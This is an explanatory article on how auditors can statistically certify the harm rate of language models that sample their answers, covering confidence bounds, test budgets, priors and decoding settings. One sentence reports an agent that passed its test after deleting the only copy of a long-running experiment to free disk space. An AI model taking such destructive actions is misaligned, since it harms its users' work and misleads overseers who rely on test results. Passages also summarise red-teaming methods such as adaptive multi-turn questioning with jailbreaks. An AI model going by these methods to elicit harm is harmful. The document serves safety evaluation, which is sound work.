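# Certifying the behaviour of language models whose outputs are randomly sampled

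## What an audit of a randomly sampling model has to state

A language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time, for example by answering a question. Companies use such models in chat services, medical information lines, customer-support desks and agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools such as a web browser or a database. Before release, and often afterwards, someone tests the model for output that its operator wants to exclude, such as a dangerous drug dose or help with a crime. A behavioural audit uses the results to make a claim about how often such output occurs.

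Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a question one day and give a harmful answer to it the next. Even if every answer in a test is harmless, those answers are only a small sample of the ones the model could give, and auditors need statistics to work out how much the sample reveals about the rest. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

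### How a model draws an answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The same text yields the same probabilities as long as the model's weights and the numerical details of the computation stay fixed. Randomness enters at decoding, the procedure that turns these probabilities into text.

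*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that has read a refund request. Only four tokens can come next, and each starts a different action: look up the order (probability 63.7%), escalate the case (20.2%), ask a clarifying question (14.2%) or deny the request (1.9%). Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, so every run looks up the order. Sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities. The program lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. About one run in fifty therefore denies the refund. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the answer ends. An early difference therefore affects everything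 after it. In an agent, it can lead to a different database query or payment, whereas in a chatbot it would only change the wording.

Operators can adjust the probabilities from which each token is drawn. A temperature below 1 sharpens them, and one above 1 flattens them. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest, while top-k sampling keeps the k most probable. With top-p at 0.9, the denial in the refund example becomes impossible because the three more likely tokens already cover 98%; at 0.99 it is possible again. A deterministic algorithm generates the random numbers, and its starting number, the seed, fixes their whole sequence. An auditor who logs the seed can reproduce a sampled answer exactly if the model, the text and the computation also match. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding can produce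 repetitive text, which is one reason to sample.

### Harm probability

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations, and a sampling model gives nearly all of them a tiny but nonzero probability. Safety training moves most of the probability onto refusals and harmless replies, but it rarely leaves all other replies with a probability of exactly zero.

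This is how a model can refuse a query 9,999 times and answer it once. Suppose that nearly every reply to the query opens with a refusal, but that one draw in 5,000 produces some odd opening token instead, and that half of the replies with that opening go on to be harmful. One reply in 10,000 is then harmful. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, found a real opening of this kind: a token that stayed among the ten likeliest despite its low probability, and after which the model went on to harmful answers. Ordinary sampling on the same computing budget turned up none. (Their judge in that test was a short list of words, so "harmful" there means only that one of the words appeared.)

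The harm probability p(x) is the probability that a judge labels one sampled answer to a fixed query x as harmful. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk. Computing it exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers. There are far too many answers for that, so auditors estimate it.

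An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much an auditor can miss by checking only one answer. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a refusal). They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
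|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count is 5 requests on the greedy test and about 230 after repeated sampling. The safety ranking of models can also change with the number of samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples but less safe beyond about 1,000.

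The figures in the right-hand column may partly reflect errors by the judge model that labelled all of the answers. If it wrongly flagged even one harmless answer in 10,000, that error alone would give 63% of the requests at least one "harmful" answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the data do not show which flagged answers were actually harmful. Still, it would be hard to explain the whole gap by the judge's mistakes, and the gap is what matters to an auditor who was planning to ask each question once.

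### Two sources of chance

When a model is in use, chance determines both which query arrives and which answer the model gives. The queries come from a population called the input distribution, and the average of p(x) over that population is the harm rate of a randomly chosen response. Angell and colleagues observe that most safety evaluations have concentrated on the queries, collecting diverse prompts or searching for adversarial ones, and have sampled only one or a few answers to each.

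Decoding settings affect how much of the uncertainty about harm comes from which queries arrive and how much comes from which response the model samples. Under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, every query has a harm probability of either 0 or 1, so the only uncertainty is whether a query with probability 1 will arrive. Under sampling, a query whose greedy answer is harmless may have a small harm probability, and the model may usually refuse a query whose greedy answer is harmful.

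The arithmetic is the same whichever draw produces the harm. If each of n independent responses has probability p of being harmful, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability p that a response is harmful is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a test of 300 responses contains no harmful response is 0.9999^300, or 97%. The test would therefore come back clean almost always, whether or not the model had the harmful behaviour. But even if p is only 1 in a million, a service that sends out a million responses a day has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response on a given day.

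The expected number of harmful responses per day is exactly one, but about 37% of days would have none, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. The chance of at least one on a given day is therefore about 63%. Angell and colleagues use these same figures in a footnote and treat this chance as roughly n × p, which would make it 100%. This approximation works only when n × p is far below 1.

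A million responses is a modest volume for a widely used model. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If one in a million responses to those messages were harmful, there would be about 2,500 harmful responses a day.

### Three quantities that a claim can be about

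"The model's risk" can mean several different quantities. Jones and colleagues define three for a set of n queries with harm probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.

- Worst-query risk is the largest harm probability among the n queries: max(p₁, …, pₙ).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries in the input distribution whose harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ, such as 0.5. It counts the queries that produce the harm routinely.
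- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). When all the harm probabilities are equal, this is the formula above.

These can give very different results. For example, suppose three deployments each receive 10,000 queries. In deployment A, every query has a 1 in 10,000 probability of harm. In deployment B, one query has a harm probability of 0.6, and in deployment C, one has a harm probability of 0.02. All other queries in B and C have a harm probability of zero.

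| Deployment | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency above 0.5 | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all queries at 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 63% |
| B: one query at 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 60% |
| C: one query at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 2% |

A has the highest aggregate risk of the three and by far the lowest worst-query risk. Which ranking is right depends on who is sending queries and how often. Someone who has found the bad query in C can send it 100 times and have an 87% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once, while sending any single query to A 100 times gives about a 1% chance. An operator who worries about ordinary traffic, where nobody is looking for harmful answers, should prefer C. The remedies also differ, because blocking one query fixes B but no block list fixes A.

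Deployment A is an idealisation, but it is not far-fetched. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high harm probability. (Their main contribution is a way to forecast all three quantities for volumes much larger than the test.)

The choice of quantity also determines how to test. If queries arrive independently from one input distribution, aggregate risk depends only on the average harm probability. An auditor can estimate that average by drawing queries at random and taking one answer to each, without learning which queries are dangerous. Worst-query risk and behaviour frequency require a separate estimate for each query, which usually means taking many answers to the same query. With only one answer per query, an auditor would get nearly the same results for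 deployments A and B.

### What the claim has to fix

An audit of a model used by an imaginary medical information line might support this claim: with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses to questions like those in last quarter's logs contain a dangerous dose, as judged by a panel of pharmacists, when the model samples at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 and can consult a fixed copy of a drug database. Nearly every detail is included because changing it would change the 1 in 100,000 figure.

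An audit has to state its unit, which here is the response but could be the conversation or, for an agent, the whole task. A conversation with ten responses has ten chances of harm, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 per response is about 1 in 10,000 per conversation. Claims per response also fit agentic work poorly, because a single request can set off a long series of steps. According to OpenAI's 2026 post *Building abundant intelligence*, agentic work through its coding agent Codex makes up 99.8% of weekly output tokens across the company.

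The input distribution matters at least as much. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, gives the example claim that responses to a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts are safe with probability at least 0.99. The same system would presumably have a far lower rate of unsafe responses to everyday questions, and both figures would be correct. A related mistake is to test on a fixed list of questions and then make claims about questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions on the list, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Safety claims need the same separation. Wording matters too, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasings of a request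 could change its harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Even a well-drawn sample from the logs represents only past users. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

An audit has to state the decoding settings because the probability of harm depends on both the model and those settings. In one demonstration by Nazeri and colleagues, the same model given the same prompt produced no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

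Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation due to token sampling from variation that comes from outside the model, such as a changed web page, a new database row, a timeout or revised instructions. A seed controls only the sampling. If the drug database changes after the audit, the model receives different text and its probabilities change. An auditor making a claim about a system with live tools therefore has to state which version of the tools they tested, or describe the range of conditions the test covered.

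An audit also has to state which judge it used to decide whether an answer was harmful. Nazeri and colleagues treat the judge as an oracle that returns 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and they allow it to be a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Those three would give three different harm probabilities for the same model. A single classifier would also give different probabilities at different cut-offs. The judge that Angell and colleagues used scores answers in five steps from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. The audit also has to state when the judge is applied. Nazeri and colleagues assume that an answer which has become harmful at some token stays harmful whatever follows. That assumption is sensible for a leaked recipe but more debatable for a wrong dose that the next sentence corrects.

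Last, the audit has to state the limit on the failure rate and the confidence level. The auditor draws N queries independently, counts k failures and uses N and k to compute an upper confidence bound, a value that falls below the true failure rate with at most a stated probability. If the bound is under the limit, the auditor accepts the claim. A confidence level of 95% means that, over many audits, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that 95% of responses are safe. It also accounts only for sampling error, not for a judge that misclassifies responses or a set of logs that is unrepresentative.

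### Where the limit comes from

An auditor can derive the limit from two numbers that the operator should already know. If the system will produce N responses in a year and the operator can accept an average of H harmful ones, the harm rate must stay below H/N. The imaginary medical line answers 200,000 questions a year. If its operator can accept two dangerous answers a year, perhaps because a nurse reviews the records and catches most of them, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

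A stricter operator might ask for no more than a 5% chance of any dangerous answer in the whole year. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^200,000 = 0.05 gives p of about 1 in 3.9 million, which is 39 times tighter, although the two requirements sound similar. For a service of ChatGPT's size, even the more lenient kind of requirement is strict, because one harmful response a day out of 2.5 billion is a harm rate of 4 in 10 billion.

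Narrowing the claim can make it much easier to test. Suppose that only 1% of the medical line's questions concern doses, and that a dangerous dose can come up only in reply to those. A limit of two dangerous answers among 2,000 dose questions, or 1 in 1,000, then protects patients as well as a limit of 1 in 100,000 across all responses. But someone has to verify that the other 99% are harmless.

Other fields set limits in this way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Comparing a language model's error rate with that target means little unless the model's rate has a unit equivalent to the flight hour and counts errors of equivalent severity. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99%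 of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% can still have a good average. The same reasoning favours setting a separate limit for each grade of harm.

For agents, the limit also has to account for the number of steps in a task. If each step has an independent chance q of a harmful action, a task of s steps has a chance 1 − (1 − q)^s of containing at least one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, which averaged 28 steps on software repair and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, with some as long as 200. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, a 33-step task has a 3.2% chance of containing a harmful action, and a 200-step task has an 18% chance. An operator who wants fewer than 1 harmful task in 10,000 at 33 steps needs a rate of about 3 in a million per step.

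However, steps are not independent. In the same runs, a mistaken step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be mistaken. These figures cover mistakes of all kinds, most of them harmless, but harmful actions may well cluster in the same way. Suppose a step goes wrong 5% of the time after a correct step and 60% of the time after a wrong one. Over a long run, about 11% of steps are wrong. An auditor who puts 11% into the formula for a 33-step task gets a 98% chance of at least one error. The true figure is 82%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, with more errors in each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than an established law, and describes the alternative as runs that either go fine or fail catastrophically.

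It is safer to treat the whole task as the unit of testing and have the judge read every step. The outcome alone is a poor guide. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, the agent passed its test after deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. Testing whole tasks removes the need to assume that the steps within a task are independent, but each data point then requires running and reading some thirty steps.

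## What a run of clean tests can prove

An auditor who samples n answers and finds no harmful one has not shown that the harm rate is zero, only that a high rate would have been unlikely to give this result. For independent answers, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, as before, and the upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to the error the auditor is prepared to accept. For 95% confidence, the auditor solves

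(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred clean answers therefore support, at most, a claim of "less than 1 in 100". At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Limit on the harm rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed at 99% confidence |
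|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires about 50% more tests, while a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many. For the imaginary medical line, a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean answers, or a year and a half of its traffic. Generating them is easy, but if a pharmacist needs a minute to judge each one, the judging takes 5,000 hours. For the narrower claim about dose questions, with its limit of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 50 hours.

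The formula applies only when test outcomes are independent trials with the same failure probability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists the conditions for this. The tester draws each case independently from the population of real use, the configuration stays fixed, the system resets between cases, and the judge is accurate. Zhao separates this acceptance testing from debug testing, which targets hard or suspicious cases to find faults. If a red team's 3,000 best attacks all fail, that is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the harm rate for ordinary users is below 1 in 1,000, because the attacks are not a random sample of ordinary use.

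### When the test finds failures

For any number of failures k, auditors can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only α/2, where α is the accepted error chance. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. In symbols, the upper end p solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2,

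where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With no failures, the sum has one term and the bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), the form that Nazeri and colleagues use. At 95% confidence that is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n, because the interval reserves half of the 5% for errors at its lower end. An auditor who only needs an upper bound can put the whole 5% there, as the table below does.

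| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 1,051,000 |

A plan that allows no failures requires the fewest tests, but it rejects many good models. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit, it has a 26% chance of producing at least one in 300,000 tests and failing the audit. If the auditor runs 474,000 tests and allows one failure, the same model has a 92% chance of passing.

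Nazeri and colleagues point out two awkward features of the interval when it is applied to a single prompt. Its lower end stays at zero until a failure appears, and each new failure makes both ends jump upwards, so more testing can loosen the upper bound. In one of their experiments, a budget of 1,000 generated tokens bought about a dozen answers. All were clean, and the upper bound was 26%. (Some methods do better than plain counting, and a later section covers them.)

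### How much the starting belief matters

A confidence level describes how the procedure performs over many audits, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular model meets its limit. Suppose auditors test 1,000 models at 95% confidence against a failure rate limit of 1 in 100,000, and that 950 have rates just above the limit while 50 are far below it. About 48 of the bad models will pass by luck, along with nearly all of the good ones. Roughly half of the certificates will then be false, even though only about 5% of the bad models passed.

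To calculate the probability that a particular model's harm rate is below a limit L, an auditor has to start with a belief about the rate, called a prior, and update it with the test results using Bayes' rule. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability after n clean tests is 1 − (1 − L)^(n+1), which agrees with the rule of three to within one test. The same prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m answers will also be clean, so after n clean answers, the chance that the next n will all be clean is about 50%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the equivalent result for hours of running time.

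Other priors give very different answers. Below are the results for 10,000 clean tests and a limit of 1 in 100,000.

| Prior | Probability that the rate is below the limit |
|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 9.5% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that puts more weight near 0 and 1 | 35% |
| 50% chance that the rate is exactly zero, otherwise all rates equally likely | 99.99% |

All three auditors saw the same 10,000 answers. The third auditor's confidence comes from assuming that the model might be perfect. That assumption can be reasonable for conventional software, since a short program may contain no faults. It's much harder to defend for a model that samples its outputs, because sampling gives nearly every possible answer a probability above zero.

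Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar case, in which an assessor sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their examples, the assessor must have believed before the test that this chance was at least about 46%, so the test contributed almost nothing.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the worst answer. With this 90% belief and 10,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 10,000 are also clean is at least 88% by their formula. With a 50% belief, the lower bound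 is 75%. Before any testing, the two bounds would have been 81% and 45%. The result still depends heavily on the prior, but the assessor has to defend only one number.

### Many queries or many answers

An auditor with a fixed budget can ask many queries once or a few queries many times. If the auditor draws m queries and samples r answers to each, the variance of the estimated mean harm rate is

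B/m + W/(m × r).

Here B is the variance of the harm probability p(x) across queries, and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which measures how random the answers to a single query are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) derives the same two-part form for a different average over prompts. Asking for more answers per query reduces only the W term. If the total number of answers is fixed at N, the variance is (r × B + W)/N, which is smallest when r is 1. So an auditor who wants the mean rate and pays per answer should ask each query once.

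As with deployments A and B earlier, testing one answer per query doesn't show how the harm is distributed. However many queries are tested, it can't distinguish a model that fails 1 time in 10,000 on every query from one that always fails on 1 query in 10,000 and never on the rest. Testing repeated answers to the same query gives sharply different results for the two models.

| How the auditor spends 30,000 answers | Chance of finding a failure if every query fails 1 time in 10,000 | Chance of finding a failure if 1 query in 10,000 always fails |
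|---|---|---|
| 30,000 queries, one answer each | 95% | 95% |
| 300 queries, 100 answers each | 95% | 3% |

If all 30,000 answers in the second plan are clean, the valid upper bound on the failure rate, without further assumptions, is 3 divided by the number of queries, or 1 in 100. An auditor who applied the rule of three to the number of answers would instead claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. That claim is not justified, because a model that always fails on 1 in 1,000 queries and never on the rest would usually pass the same test.

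This affects the medical line too. Last quarter's logs contain about 50,000 questions, so 300,000 draws from them would use each question about six times. Those draws give a valid bound of 1 in 100,000 for the logged questions. For questions patients have not yet asked, the logs provide at most 50,000 independent draws, which support a bound of about 1 in 17,000.

A sensible compromise is to ask many queries once and repeat any that fail. If 100 repeats are all clean, the failure was probably a rare draw. If all 100 fail, the auditor has found a query to block. These repeats are for diagnosis, and the auditor should leave them out of the count used to calculate the bound. Repeated answers also help in comparing two models. Wang considers a 164-question coding test on which models score about 50%. With one answer per question and without matching questions between the models, a difference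 must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports the most direct recent experiment on sampling depth. It tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by risk category. The shallow test took 3 answers per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test took 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

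In the shallow test, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had no failures. Failures included incoherent answers as well as harmful ones. The average failure rate was 14.4%; three models had rates between about 7% and 11%, and one had a rate of 31.9%. The deep test found intermittent failures on prompts that had looked safe, and the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimate stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers.

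Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. That is a fair description for individual prompts, since three clean answers only show, with 95% confidence, that a prompt's failure rate is below 63%, and even 100 only lower that bound to 3%. But it doesn't hold for the mean failure rate across prompts. Three independent answers per prompt give an unbiased estimate of that mean, because the rare prompts that fail early balance the many that don't. The share of prompts with at least one failure does grow as more answers are sampled. If the mean rate also climbed, with all settings unchanged, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the answers were not independent.

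### Stopping, rerunning and near-duplicate queries

All of these bounds assume that the auditor fixed the number of tests in advance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, so that it should pass a 95% audit at most 5% of the time. The auditor checks after 300,000 tests and passes the model if there are no failures. Otherwise, the auditor continues to 474,000 tests and allows one failure, then if necessary to 630,000 and allows two. Each check on its own would wrongly pass the model 5% of the time, but the model's chance of passing at one of the three is 9.4%. More checks would raise it further.

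An auditor who samples until the tenth harmful answer, then divides ten by the number of tests, will overestimate a small rate by about 11% on average. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used a similar rule to measure how often models solved maths problems. It took at least 16,384 samples per problem and continued until there were 10 successes or 32,768 samples. This is a practical way to spend computing time on hard problems, but a certificate that uses such a rule needs a bound designed for that rule.

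Rerunning the test with new samples after a failure is worse, because a model at the limit has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts and a 51% chance within 14. Reporting only the last run hides this. Changing the model between attempts doesn't remove the problem, because the change may not have helped. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failures. The new version therefore starts again from zero clean tests. An auditor who expects several attempts can keep the total chance of error below 5% by dividing it between them, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The second attempt then needs about 4.4/L clean tests instead of 3/L, where L is the limit.

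Similar queries also weaken the evidence from a clean run, though less visibly. Suppose a test set contains 2,000 queries, made by rewording each of 100 originals 20 times. If the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the usual survey-sampling correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 2,000 queries then carry about as much information as 190 independent ones, and a clean run supports a bound on the failure rate of roughly 1.6% instead of 0.15%. Salako and Muhammad report that in earlier work by Salako and Zhao, even small departures from independence significantly affected conservative reliability claims. Auditors rarely know the correlation, especially when they have seen no failures to estimate it from, so the cautious course is to count only the 100 originals.

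### Bounding harm over conversations

Turns in a conversation depend on one another, so the natural unit to test is the whole conversation. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C3LLM, which defines a probability distribution over conversations, samples from it and computes a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the share that turn harmful.

They started with 68 scenarios from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests: 28 chemical or biological and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, they had language models write 100 questions related to the harmful goal but less openly dangerous. They then linked questions with similar meanings into a network. A conversation is a sequence of these questions, and there are four ways of drawing one:

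- picking questions at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak to each;
- following links through the network;
- following links to a final question close to the harmful goal;
- adapting to the model, by moving towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

GPT-4o judged 50 sampled conversations for each combination of scenario and method, checking whether any response in a conversation revealed the harmful target. The table shows the median 95% intervals for the cybercrime scenarios under two of the methods.

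| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Nova Premier's figures are low largely because its built-in guardrails often blocked unsafe content. On the chemical and biological scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.1–10.6% under all four methods, which corresponds to one harmful conversation in 50.

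These results are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that one is safe. A lower bound of 72% shows that DeepSeek-R1 is unsafe on those conversations, subject to errors by the judge. But 50 clean conversations give an interval of 0–7.1%, so no model could have done better, and a 7% chance of catastrophic output would be unacceptable in almost any deployment. Certifying a rate below 1 in 1,000 for a single scenario and method would take about 3,000 clean conversations, 60 times as many as the study used.

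Each figure also applies only to the distribution of questions used to measure it. Claude Sonnet 4's interval rises from 2.8–20.5% to 19.5–46.7% when the questions adapt to its refusals, and neither distribution resembles ordinary traffic. There are also 1,632 intervals across 68 scenarios, four methods and six models, and at 95% confidence up to about 80 of them could miss the true rate. These misses have little effect on the medians, but they matter a lot to anyone who picks out the worst scenario.

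### The limits argued in 1993

Reliability engineers faced the same calculation decades earlier, for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would run for more than a million years on average before a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

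Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. When they applied one such model to six test programs, finding the last bug that needed removing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted. An operator who multiplies a model's harm rate by a safety filter's general miss rate also assumes independence. However, the harmful answers that training fails to prevent may also be the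 ones the filter tends to miss.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian analysis. They also considered good development practice, formal proof and experience with similar products, and found that combining such evidence helped only modestly. They thought better statistics could not solve the problem because there was too little evidence.

The most effective reply is that some systems can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested fast. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculated, the million years shrink to 16 days. Their paper dealt with real-time control and did not cover such systems. Language models are closer to these systems, because many copies can answer test queries in parallel. The 3 million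 responses needed for a limit of 1 in a million are less than two minutes of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. The earlier limit of one harmful response a day, or 4 in 10 billion, would need about 7.5 billion clean responses, which is three days of that traffic.

Someone still has to judge all those responses, though. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed, twenty years after their earlier paper, that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test environment and the judge are trustworthy. The limit on what can be claimed depends on the system and on how much evidence its assessors can obtain. Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no claim below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 can ever be supported.

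Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. This suits language models well, since their operators can control how much traffic a new version receives. But the evidence comes from real users, who suffer the consequences of any failure, and later users may ask different things.

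Another option is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety assessment could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Anything stricter had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For the medical line, that could be a nurse who checks every dose before the patient sees it. If the nurse catches 99 of every 100 dangerous answers the model produces, the model can give dangerous answers 100 times as often without increasing the patient's risk, which cuts the required test from 300,000 clean answers to 3,000.

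## Choosing temperature and other decoding settings for the test

The counts in the previous section apply only to the decoding settings the auditor used to draw the answers. In many safety benchmarks, the model answers each question once at temperature 0, as Broadwater notes, whereas most deployed services sample. The rate of a rare harmful answer can differ between the two by a factor of a thousand or more.

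### What temperature does to a rare token

At each step the model gives every token i a score zᵢ, called a logit. At temperature T, the program turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The ratio between any two tokens' probabilities at temperature T is their ratio at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/T. Suppose only two tokens can open an answer, one leading to a refusal and the other to harm. If the harmful opening has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, the ratio is 1 to 999. Temperature 0.5 squares that ratio, to about 1 to 1 million, and temperature 2 takes its square root, about 1 to 32.

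| Temperature | Harmful opening with 0.1% at temperature 1 | Harmful opening with 51% at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 52.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 51.4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 50.5% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing the rare opening at least once, an auditor needs about 3 million answers at temperature 0.5, 3,000 at temperature 1 and 100 at temperature 2. But a lower temperature isn't always safer, as the right-hand column shows, because it favours whichever token is already most likely. Greedy decoding always produces a harmful opening that has a 51% chance under sampling, but never one that has a 49% chance. A greedy test therefore can't distinguish a query that gets harmful answers almost half the time under sampling from one that never does.

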